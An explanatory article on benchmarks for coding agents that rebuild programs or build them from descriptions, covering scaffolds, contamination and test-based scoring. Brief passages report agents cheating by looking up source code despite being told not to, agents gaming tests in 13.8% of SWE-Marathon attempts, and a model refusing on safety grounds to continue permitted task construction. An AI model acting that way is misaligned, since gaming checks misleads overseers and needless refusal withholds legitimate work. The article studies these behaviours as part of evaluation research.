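# How well AI models build large programs and recreate games, and what the results show

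## What it means to say that a model built a program

A coding agent is a software system in which a large language model writes code, runs it, reads the results and revises its work with little or no human involvement. Since early 2026, researchers and companies have reported that such agents rebuilt existing command-line tools, produced codebases of a hundred thousand lines or more, and recreated well-known video games from a short request. The reports describe quite different achievements in much the same words. One agent could run the original program and compare outputs as often as it needed, another had only a written description, and a third had the source code and had to translate it. The standard of success also varies, from passing all of several thousand tests to satisfying one person who played the game for two hours.

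### One session, step by step

A language model on its own turns text into more text, which it handles as tokens, or word fragments represented as numbers. To let the model act on a computer, developers surround it with a scaffold, also called a harness. This software sends the model instructions, offers it tools, carries out the tool calls in its output and passes back the results. An agent is the model and scaffold running together in a loop.

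*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before the model receives that request, the scaffold builds a longer prompt that contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, the rules on which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, the current working directory, and finally the request itself. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to run one command, which prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next reply may contain another command, such as an edit to the file. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of a tool call. By then the main product is on the disk, in the files that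 the agent changed.

Building a large program repeats the same loop hundreds or thousands of times, and the prompt grows with each round. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call, counting input and output together. When the conversation nears that limit, the scaffold can replace the earlier history with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary in its product Claude Code keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Compaction always loses some information, and Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard a detail whose importance becomes clear only later, perhaps after hours of work on a long project.

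A token budget caps the total that an agent may read and write in one attempt. Most of that total is rereading, because each call to the model sends the history again, so the total is a poor guide to how much code the agent wrote. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published the token counts for a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 recreated the card game Slay the Spire in a terminal. The run used 26.0 million tokens, of which about 25.4 million were text that the system had already processed and stored. The model wrote only 191,676, less than 1%. The context window limited each call to 64,000 tokens, so the agent must have called the model at least 400 times.

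The scaffold also affects how well a model does. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Such results measure the model and scaffold together, even when the headline names only the model.

### Four tasks under one headline

Rebuilding an existing program means writing new code that behaves like a reference program without access to its source. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets 200 such tasks, each based on an open-source program. The agent gets the documentation and a compiled executable that it can run but not inspect, with no source code or tests. Because it can try any input and observe the output, it can in principle learn everything about the program's behaviour, but it has to find the inputs that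 reveal it. It learns nothing about how the original code is organised. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, has the same basic design but adds example tests.

An agent that builds from a written description has no running original to consult, so it must guess whatever the description leaves out or supply it from its training. When METR's researcher left one mechanic out of the specification for a second card game, Balatro, the finished game also lacked it, and the researcher attributed the omission to the prompt.

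In porting, the agent receives the source code and moves it to another language or framework. The design already exists, so the agent can translate it piece by piece, whereas an agent rebuilding a program has to devise a structure for the whole thing. Porting can still take a long time. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 long projects, includes a task to rewrite the web framework Next.js on top of a different build tool, Vite. ZenML's *Project-Scale Autonomous Coding Agent Benchmarking with Multi-Hour Trajectories* (2026) describes an attempt in which the agent started with a repository and 325 failing tests and worked for nine hours.

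The fourth task is changing a large existing codebase. The agent gets the full repository and a request, such as a bug report or a feature to add. Earlier developers have made most of the design decisions, and the difficulty is finding the right place to change the code without breaking anything else.

You can't tell from a project's name which of these an agent did. One ProgramBench task is to rebuild the PHP interpreter from its executable. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) also includes a PHP interpreter among its 69 tasks, but the agent writes a first working version from scratch and then extends it over several further steps. Of those 69 tasks, 34 start from an empty or skeleton workspace and 35 from an existing open-source codebase, so an average over all of them combines two kinds of work.

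### Zero-shot, one-shot and what the model learned in training

In research papers, a "one-shot" prompt contains one worked example, a few-shot prompt contains a few, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. In popular use, "one-shot" means that the user typed a single prompt and sent no follow-up. The agent may still have gone through its loop hundreds of times, testing and repairing the program.

Both terms describe the prompt, and neither rules out contamination, which means that the training data contained all or much of a task's solution. The best evidence of contamination comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark's tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem text and of the human-written fix, down to line numbers. Claude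 Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. The questioning ran for up to 15 turns and used prompts designed to draw out memorized material, so it shows that the material was in the training data but provides less evidence about ordinary attempts. OpenAI also found a case during normal problem-solving, in a task whose hidden tests required a parameter that the task text did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

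A model can also know a program's behaviour without having seen its code. The source code of Slay the Spire is not public, and METR's researcher saw no reason to expect it in the training data. But fan wikis document the rules so thoroughly that a reader could learn nearly everything about how the game works.

### How tests become a score

Most benchmarks score an agent's program by running it on many inputs and checking the outputs. The agent can use visible tests while it works, but held-out tests are used only for scoring. If every test were visible, an agent could store the expected answers in a lookup table instead of writing a general program, so Epoch AI holds out an average of 34% of the tests in MirrorCode. ProgramBench hides all its tests, which also makes the task harder because the agent has no official check on its progress and must judge for itself when to stop.

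The same test results can yield very different scores. An average pass rate gives credit for each test passed, while all-or-nothing scoring counts a task as solved only if every test passes. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that none of nine models fully solved any of the 200 ProgramBench tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six tasks (3%). The median task has 770 tests, so a program that passes at least 95% of them may still fail 38.

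Yang and colleagues prefer all-or-nothing scores because a single failure can point to a fundamental flaw, and because the share of tests passed does not reliably track the share of features that work. But one faulty test makes a task impossible to solve, however good the program, so all-or-nothing scores can be trusted only if someone has audited the tests. Partial scores are best kept for comparing models on the same tasks.

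Code can also pass tests and still be poor. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed changes written by AI agents. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

Lines of code are even weaker evidence, because they measure only size. Yang and colleagues count about 278,000 lines in the original PHP interpreter, while the reference solution for the PHP task in *Multi-step SWE* has about 37,000. Both could be described as "a PHP interpreter", though they cover different versions and different amounts of the language. Line counts also depend on coding style. The models in ProgramBench tended to put everything into a single file with long functions, while human developers had divided the work among many files. A small change isn't necessarily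 easy, either. In *Multi-step SWE*, the later steps alter far less code than the first, but agents still spent a median of 45 minutes on each. To gauge difficulty, researchers more often estimate how long a skilled person would need, which is the basis of the "time horizon" measure.

### From single functions to whole programs

Early coding benchmarks such as HumanEval tested whether a model could write one Python function. SWE-bench, released in 2023, used real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and in 2024 OpenAI published a cleaned-up set of 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench then gave agents a full command-line environment. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. One reason was contamination. The other was that reviewers found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of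 the 138 problems they audited, which were ones OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but withdrew that advice later in the year. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken too. Meanwhile, several groups had started testing models on whole programs. ProgramBench appeared in May 2026, and MirrorCode and *SWE-Marathon* followed in June. Attempts in *SWE-Marathon* average 27.2 million tokens, and the agents in its first results solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

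### The record a claim needs

Readers need to know the conditions of the run to judge a claim that an agent built a program. METR's note on Slay the Spire is informal, but it describes nearly all of those conditions.

| Item | METR's Slay the Spire run, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Task text | A written specification for a terminal version with one of the four characters and no unlockable content |
| Model and version | Claude Opus 4.6 at its "max" reasoning setting |
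| Scaffold | A simple loop with a 64,000-token window and compaction at 75% full |
| Internet access | Yes |
| Budget | 60 million tokens, of which the agent used 26.0 million |
| Number of attempts | One (Balatro took two) |
| Human help | The researcher wrote the specification with two AI assistants; the note mentions no help during the run |
| Scorer and method | The same researcher, who played for about two hours without a strict rubric |

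Internet access can change what a result means. When Yang and colleagues gave models internet access but told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the model had looked up the original source code. These rates are rough because the judges often disagreed.

A record of a run should give both the budget limit and the amount the model used. Epoch AI's leaderboard for MirrorCode allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, while most attempts in the original paper had 1 billion tokens and no time limit. Epoch AI cautions against comparing the two sets of scores directly. A larger budget does not guarantee a better program. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), success rose with token use at first, then levelled off or fell, because many long runs went on repeated searching and failed repairs. The record should also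 include computing resources, since a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings to measure the effect on scores.

The number of attempts matters because agents give different results from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, its chance of succeeding every time is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%. Showing only the best of three runs reflects the second figure. People can also help the agent between attempts, which many online demonstrations would not disclose. METR's note reports that its researcher found the first Balatro version hard to navigate, wrote a clearer specification for the interface and ran the agent again.

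A human scorer can notice a clumsy menu or a confusing map that an output test would miss. But when the person who ran the experiment is the only judge and has no rubric, another player could rate the same program differently.

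## Rebuilding an existing program without its source code

MirrorCode and ProgramBench are the two main benchmarks for rebuilding a program that the agent can run but whose source code it can't read. Both count a task as solved only if the new program passes every test. In the papers that introduced them, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks and none of ProgramBench's. The gap probably has more to do with how the two teams wrote their tests and ran their agents than with program size. ProgramBench includes some enormous programs, but most are of ordinary size.

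### A MirrorCode run from start to finish

METR funded MirrorCode and developed it with the research institute Epoch AI. Rein (2026) announced preliminary results in *MirrorCode* on 10 April 2026, and the full benchmark followed in June. It has 25 target programs, all of which take typed commands and return text. They include Unix utilities, interpreters, compression and cryptography tools, and software for biologists. One of the simplest prints a calendar. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple, has about 61,000 lines of code, and that qsv_select, which picks and reorders the columns of a table, has about 87,000. Reordering columns doesn't require that much code, so the second count presumably covers the whole toolkit to which qsv_select belongs and is a poor guide to how much the agent had to write.

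Each task pairs a program with the programming language the agent must use. Epoch AI has released 22 of the programs as open source and keeps the other three private. There are six languages, so the open-source programs make 132 tasks. One of the languages, Ada, is much rarer than Go in models' training text.

The agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains the documentation, example tests and the original program, which the agent may run with any arguments but cannot open. Epoch AI cuts off internet access so that the agent can't look up the source code or download a library that already does much of what the program does.

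The simple scaffold gives the agent a command line, a text editor and a way to submit, and it uses compaction in long sessions. It also has a tool that runs the agent's current code against the visible tests and returns the results without ending the session. Because these tests are a sample of the inputs the scorers chose, the agent can see which features count, how exactly its output has to match, and what is still wrong. In principle, the agent could run the original program on the same inputs itself, but it would not know which inputs the scorers had chosen.

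After the agent submits, the scorer copies its code to a second sandbox that doesn't contain the original, so a program that just passes its input to the original will fail. The scorer then runs the code on all the visible and held-out tests, which number in the hundreds or thousands for each program, and compares the normal output and error messages with the original's. Even a missing space fails a test. Epoch AI took the tests from the original programs' test suites, created them from real-world data, and generated them with the help of a language model. It also screened the target programs for signs of memorisation and had an agent try to cheat.

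### What the models rebuilt

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that in the main results from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the same figure for Opus 4.7. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simple programs such as the calendar.

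Clark quotes a higher figure from the paper, which is that at least one run passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs, or 68%. This count pools all the models, languages and attempts, so it reflects the best result by any agent, while the 56% is one model's average. For another four programs, the best run passed more than 99% of the tests, and for the remaining four, no run did that well. The agents had the most trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and reformats Python code, and also did badly on giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, a library for authenticating email. Ruff applies a long list of separate rules, and an agent that gets one right can still get the next wrong, which may be part of the reason it was difficult.

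According to The Decoder, failed attempts at MirrorCode typically passed 90% or more of the tests, so the benchmark would have looked nearly solved if 90% had counted as a pass.

Accounts differ on how well the agents did with the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the "Large" group, while Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented pkl, which at 61,000 lines is several times the size of most hand-built examples. These accounts could both be true if Epoch AI did not put pkl in the Large group, or if "successfully" includes a run that missed a test or two, as it does for the biology program gotree, discussed below.

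Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the benchmark's home page, describes a run on one of the largest tasks that lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The run shows that the scaffold can keep an agent working for weeks, but these figures don't include a score. If The Decoder is right about the Large group, the run did not end in a full solution.

Costs do not follow a steady trend either. The Decoder reports that on the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

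Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, extrapolates much further from MirrorCode, suggesting that very capable agents may learn to reproduce whatever they can interact with, and might eventually build their own industrial base from outside access to ours. MirrorCode is weak evidence for that, because few things outside a computer are as easy to study as its programs. Exact matching only works for programs that give repeatable output, and the agent can query them as often as it likes at no risk. It also has a manual and a large set of examples.

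### Why the leaderboard scores are a different measurement

Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses a different setup from the paper. Each attempt has a budget of 10 billion tokens and seven days. The leaderboard leaves out the Small group and keeps the 15 Medium and Large programs, two of which are private. Agents rebuild each program in two languages, generally Go and Ada, which makes 30 tasks, and they get three attempts at each task. The models run at high reasoning effort where the provider allows it.

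These changes push the score in opposite directions. Ten times the tokens should help on hard programs, although a seven-day limit would have cut off the 19-day run. Dropping the small programs removes the easiest points. If the paper's 56% weights all 25 programs equally, Opus 4.7 solved the equivalent of 14. If those 14 included all ten small programs, it solved only four of the other 15, or about 27%. That figure would be higher if it missed some of the small ones, but a model at 50% on the leaderboard could well be much stronger than Opus 4.7 was at 56% in the paper.

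Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved. Current scores are best quoted directly from the leaderboard, with the date and the configuration label, "MirrorCode (ML, +Private, 2L)".

### The gotree run

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for phylogenetic trees, the branching diagrams that biologists use to show how species are related. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several languages, at a cost of $100 to $400, so the result did not depend on one lucky run or a convenient language.

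The home page says that Opus 4.7 "solved" the task, but a footnote qualifies this. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a little-used command that changes the date annotations on a tree. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect but acknowledges that it does not count as a solution under the benchmark's rule. In the count of 25 programs, gotree therefore belongs with the four that had a run above 99%, not with the 17 that were solved.

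For a biologist who wants a working tree toolkit, "near-perfect" seems a fair description. The rule is still useful because, without it, the team could decide case by case which failures are trivial after seeing which models made them.

### The arithmetic of passing every test

All-or-nothing scoring becomes harsher as the number of tests grows. If a program has probability *p* of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has probability *p*ⁿ of passing all *n*. With 2,001 tests and a 99.9% chance of passing each, the chance of a perfect score is 0.999²⁰⁰¹, or about 13.5%. For an even chance of a perfect score, the program would need about a 99.97% chance of passing each test.

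The table gives the chance of a perfect score for test suites of several sizes, including the smallest, the median and the largest in ProgramBench.

| Number of tests | 99% per test | 99.9% per test | 99.99% per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (smallest in ProgramBench) | 10.5% | 80% | 98% |
| 770 (median in ProgramBench) | 0.04% | 46% | 93% |
| 2,001 (gotree) | practically zero | 13.5% | 82% |
| 14,645 (largest in ProgramBench) | practically zero | practically zero | 23% |

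A modest improvement in a model can thus raise its score sharply. If its chance of passing each test rises from 99% to 99.9%, its chance of solving a median ProgramBench task rises from almost zero to nearly half. A model can also score zero even if its programs work nearly all the time.

Real tests are not independent, because many of them run the same code. A gotree command has about 50 tests on average, and a mistake in the routine that reads tree files could break tests for dozens of commands. One ProgramBench target is cmatrix, a small program that fills a terminal with falling characters. BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* reports that two bugs caused all 19 test failures in Opus 4.7's version. One bug was that the program treated upper-case and lower-case colour names as different.

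When tests tend to pass or fail together, a perfect score is more likely than the formula suggests. If gotree's tests fell into 100 groups of about 20, and the tests in each group always passed or failed together, a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each group would have about a 90% chance of passing every test. Its chance of passing any single test would still be 99.9%, as before.

Tests also differ in difficulty, which has the opposite effect. If a program is certain to pass 2,000 tests and has a 10% chance of passing one more, its average chance per test is 99.96%. The formula then predicts a perfect score about 41% of the time, but the real figure is 10%. The gotree results look more like this second case, since the best versions, written in separate runs, all failed on the same obscure command.

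MirrorCode departs from the formula in one more way. The agent can keep repairing its code until every visible test passes, after which only the held-out tests can fail. If gotree had the average share of held-out tests, 34%, it would have about 680, and with a 99.9% chance of passing each one, the chance of a perfect score would be about 50% instead of 13.5%.

### How ProgramBench generates its tasks

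ProgramBench's lead author, John Yang, told Snorkel AI that he saw it as a follow-up to SWE-bench, the earlier bug-fixing benchmark. In his view, models were now good at small repairs, and the next question was whether they could put together a large application. To include many programs with little manual work, he and his colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 build the tasks.

For each open-source project, the agent compiles the program, writes the tests, and removes descriptions of how the code works internally from the documentation. The finished task is a fresh container that holds only the program, the cleaned documentation, and any files a model could not reasonably make for itself, such as images. File permissions let the model run the program but not read it, so it cannot use a decompiler to turn the program back into something like source code. The 200 programs range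 from 212 lines of code to about 2.7 million, and include the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

Yang and colleagues call their method of producing tests agent-driven fuzzing. Fuzzing is an old technique of feeding a program many varied inputs to see how it reacts. Here the agent reads the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, runs the program on inputs it chooses, and records the output. It also measures line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, and keeps adding tests to reach the remaining lines. The 200 tasks have 248,853 tests in total.

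Automatic tests are often too easy to pass. A test might check only that the program exits without an error, which almost any program will do. The team therefore used a tool to flag weak checks and had the agent rewrite them. A dummy program that does nothing useful passed 18.5% of the tests on average without the tool and 3.7% with it. The team then removed every remaining test that a dummy could pass, along with tests that the original program failed or passed only some of the time.

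On a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests covered 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. For the 12 projects whose developers maintain tests of the whole program's behaviour, the generated tests averaged 62% and the developers' tests 66%. The generated tests covered only 47% of FFmpeg's lines, so a perfect score would not show whether a rebuilt version reproduces the behaviour of the rest.

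It is unclear whether the tests are fair to the agent. Yang and colleagues argue that the agent can discover any behaviour in the tests by running the same command on the original program. Their audit found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. But an audit of option names doesn't cover the inputs used with them. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source and looked for lines that ordinary use had not reached. The agent that rebuilds the program has to think of the same unusual inputs without seeing the code that handles them. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), a critical blog post, raises a similar objection to the lack of human oversight, arguing that a model can easily list a program's options, combine them and produce hundreds of worthless tests. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a few tests of behaviour that no sensible developer would try are enough to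 make the agent fail a task.

### ProgramBench scores since May 2026

No model fully solved a task in the first results. Opus 4.7 had the most near-solutions, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Opus 4.6 followed with 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 with 1.6%, while the other models had none. Models did best on small tools such as fzf, which searches lists, and worst on FFmpeg, PHP and the typesetting program typst. The order of difficulty was much the same for all of them. Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per task on average, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, but had fewer near-solutions.

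Each model tried each task once. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* also criticises this, arguing that results probably vary more over longer runs. Having only one attempt matters most for scores near zero. A model with a 1% chance of solving each task would solve none of them about 13% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent.

The solve rate stayed at zero for about a week. On 12 May 2026, Kilian Lieret, one of the benchmark's creators, announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at both of its top two reasoning settings. One run used C and the other Python. BestHub identifies the task as cmatrix and puts the cost at $3.17 per run. A day later, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.5 at 0.5% solved and 13.5% almost solved, or one task and 27 tasks respectively. The rise in near-solutions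 from six tasks to 27 is a better sign of progress than the single solution, because it doesn't depend on one small program. Part of that rise may come from the reasoning setting, since Yang and colleagues had run all nine models at their providers' defaults.

Later announcements report much higher figures. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of two Anthropic models, lists ProgramBench scores of 84% to 93% for Claude Mythos and 79% to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. These are almost certainly percentages of tests passed, not of tasks solved. Both measures are called a "ProgramBench score", so a reader who compared the 93% with the 0.5% without checking which one each figure uses would conclude that the benchmark had been beaten within weeks.

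### Short programs in few files

ProgramBench leaves every design decision to the agent, so its results also show how models organise a program on their own. Yang and colleagues compared the agents' code with the originals in the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median rebuilt program had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. For the four models they examined more closely, the rebuilt programs had 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were 8% to 62% longer on average.

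The models also differed in how they worked. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Sonnet 4.6 changed existing files about 18 times per run. All the Claude models alternated between trying out the original program and writing code, while GPT-5.4 usually finished within 30 steps.

Yang and colleagues see a gap between how models and people design software. The results are consistent with that, but some of the difference may have simpler causes. The original programs in this comparison have a median of 3,068 lines, against 8,635 across the whole benchmark, so the sample leans towards small programs, for which a few files may be a reasonable choice. Some of the missing code could be missing features, since a program could fail a quarter of its tests and still qualify. The hidden tests also check only behaviour,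 so an agent doesn't score higher for making its code easy for someone else to extend.

The agents may also be choosing programming languages poorly. They picked Python in 36% of all runs, more than any other language, although nearly all the original programs are in Rust, Go, C or C++. When Yang and colleagues barred the models from using the original's language, the scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, but those of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%, which suggests that the GPT models had not been choosing the language that suited them best.

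### Why the two benchmarks disagree

| | MirrorCode paper, June 2026 | ProgramBench paper, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Rule for a solved task | Every test passes | Every test passes |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Source of the tests | Original test suites, real-world data, model-assisted generation | An agent with access to the source code |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens for most tasks, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
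| Language | Assigned | The agent's choice |
| Cost for Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per task on average |
| Solved by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

The rule for counting a task as solved can't explain the difference, since it is the same in both. Size can't explain it either, at least for most of the programs. Half of the ProgramBench programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, which makes them smaller than gotree, and Opus 4.7 did not fully rebuild any of them.

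A larger budget does not seem to be the answer, even though the gotree run cost 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average attempt at ProgramBench and, at 14 hours, would have exceeded the six-hour limit. ProgramBench runs rarely reached the limits. In 98.1% of them the agent submitted its program voluntarily, and Opus 4.7 made only 93 calls to the model in an average run. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back.

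That is true of the limits, but it doesn't explain why agents with hours left submitted programs that failed hundreds of tests. A likely reason is that ProgramBench agents have no visible tests. A MirrorCode agent that has passed 1,200 of its 1,300 visible tests has 100 examples of what it still needs to repair. A ProgramBench agent can make similar comparisons by running the original program and its own on the same inputs, but it has to choose the inputs itself, and nothing warns it if it stops too soon.

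An October 2026 experiment with ProgramBench supports this explanation. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team based mainly at Xiamen University, describes a scaffold that makes the agent keep working. In the first session, the model studies the original program and records how it behaves. In the second, it writes the new program from those notes, without access to the original. In the third, it runs both programs and lists the differences it finds. The model then goes back to writing, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds, so the agent can neither submit early nor explore forever. If the code no longer compiles after a round and a retry also fails, the scaffold restores the last version that compiled.

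With this scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, passed 55.71% of the tests, up from 34.87%. The agent still saw none of the hidden tests and got its feedback from comparisons it could have made all along, so much of the low score had come from stopping early and checking too little. The scaffold also helped more than extra training did. When Yang, Bao and colleagues trained the model on successful work from 1,648 similar tasks they had created, the score rose only to 42.84%. Training and scaffold together gave 56.25%, barely more than the scaffold alone. The team reports that both scores with the scaffold are higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, but this is better evidence of the scaffold's effect than of how the two models compare. A program that passes 56% of its tests is also still far from a replacement for the original.

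The quality of the tests probably explains some of the rest. Epoch AI says its tasks provide enough information to be fair, and with 25 programs a team can examine each one closely. ProgramBench has eight times as many, and its creators relied on automatic filters and an audit. If some of its tasks are impossible without seeing the source, better models and longer runs will raise the share of tests passed but leave those tasks unsolved.

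An experiment could separate these causes by showing agents two thirds of the ProgramBench tests and letting them spend as much on each program as Opus 4.7 spent on gotree. A single attempt at all 200 programs would then cost about $50,000 per model, compared with about $760 for Opus 4.7 in the original experiment.

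## Building software from a written description

In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, the original program determines what the new one should do, whereas a written description leaves some questions open. A request for an appointment calendar may not specify what should happen on the night the clocks change, so the agent has to notice the gap and choose something sensible. Scoring is also harder, because two programs can differ in design, or even in behaviour, and both be right.

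Most benchmark designers deal with the scorer's problem by putting more into the description. Tests have to call the program, so the description fixes the names of its functions or commands, what they accept and what they return. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this part the interface contract. One of its tasks is a parser for TOML, a format for configuration files. The parser must let users supply their own function for converting decimal numbers, and the contract names that option. The tests supply an exact decimal type and check that 0.1 comes back without rounding errors. Any parser that does this passes, however it works inside. A fuller contract makes scoring fairer but leaves the agent less to design.

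### Python libraries and small repositories

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the most detailed descriptions. Annotators wrote one for each of 104 open-source Python libraries, which range from 300 to 120,000 lines, and the descriptions average 18,800 tokens. The agent starts with the description and an empty folder, and has no limit on the number of rounds. The score is the average share of the original library's own tests that pass.

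The team tells annotators to include a complete directory layout and an entry for every class, function and constant in the description. An agent that follows such a description has few structural decisions left to make, although the team presents this as a test of whether agents can design a library on their own.

Even so, the results in December 2025 were poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 40.2% in the Claude Code scaffold (the abstract rounds this to "below 40%"), and GPT-5 scored 21.7%. Complete successes were rare. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had the most, passing every test for five libraries, while Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code did so for three. The leading agent did much worse on larger libraries, averaging 51.8% on those of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% on those above 4,000.

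In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues showed the agent all the tests while it worked. The average score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of perfect libraries rose from three to 18. The team stresses that the average stayed below 60%, but the sixfold rise in perfect libraries seems just as important, and it fits the earlier comparison between MirrorCode and ProgramBench. Some of the gain may have come from details that were in the tests but missing from the descriptions. A senior engineer had used failed tests to find and repair gaps in the descriptions, but the team still lists mismatches with what the tests required, such as a function with the wrong arguments, as a common cause of failure.

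*Zero2Repo*, published in October 2026, leaves the internal design to the agent and has stricter scoring. Its 17 tasks come from real projects in Python, TypeScript, Go, C++, C and Zig. Language models wrote most of the descriptions and tests from the original code. They also rewrote the projects' own tests so they didn't depend on file layout or internal helper functions. The team released a task only after a reference version had passed all its tests and deliberately faulty versions had failed. An agent has two hours, never sees the tests, and must create a marker file to submit its work. It gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

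GPT-6 Astra, run in OpenAI's Codex, solved 15 of the 17 tasks on the leaderboard of 18 October 2026. It needed a little over four hours and about $81 for the whole set. Of the 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the weakest two solved one task each. Four models appear in two scaffolds:

| Model | In its maker's scaffold | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 solved, $80.57 | 12 solved, $80.90 |
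| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 solved, $178.33 | 14 solved, $195.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 solved, $58.54 | 9 solved, $71.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 solved, $16.48 | 6 solved, $15.06 |

Each combination tried each task once, so these gaps reflect both the scaffold and luck. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, however, Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same average score in three scaffolds, within about a point. An average over thousands of tests varies less by chance than a count of perfect programs. The team also excluded Claude Fable 5.1 from the leaderboard because it sometimes refused, on safety grounds, to continue during task construction.

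The increase from three of 104 to 15 of 17 ten months later may not be due only to better models. The tests in *Zero2Repo* are also less tied to the original code, and the team deliberately took the first 11 tasks from famous projects that were very likely in the models' training data. The team replaced the projects' names, but a model could still recognise them. Across all 18 combinations, the published results show 100 successes in 198 attempts on those 11 tasks (51%) and 34 in 108 on the six newer, less familiar ones (31%). Familiarity may explain part of that difference, but the newer group also includes the one task nobody solved, a set of navigation filters in C. GPT-6 Astra in Codex did about equally well on both groups, missing one task in each.

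In *Zero2Repo*, agents that submitted a program but failed usually came close to passing. Of the 121 fully tested failures, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, and the best attempt at the navigation filters passed 316 of 320. Another 51 attempts ended without a complete test result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or quit without submitting. Near misses score zero, the same as attempts without a complete result.

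### Longer projects and whole web products

*SWE-Marathon* estimates that its tasks would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents get two to ten hours. Eight of the 20 tasks involve rebuilding or porting libraries and tools, five involve imitating web products, and the rest are machine-learning and optimisation problems. Only some of the tasks start from a description alone, such as one in which the agent must write a decompressor for the Zstandard format in C from the published standard. Most tasks come with tests that the agent may run, and the scorers hold back a stricter set for the end.

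In June 2026, the team ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 attempts. Every combination had a solve rate below 30%. Agents tried to game the tests in 13.8% of attempts, and those attempts earned no credit. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so these results predate the models that lead *Zero2Repo*.

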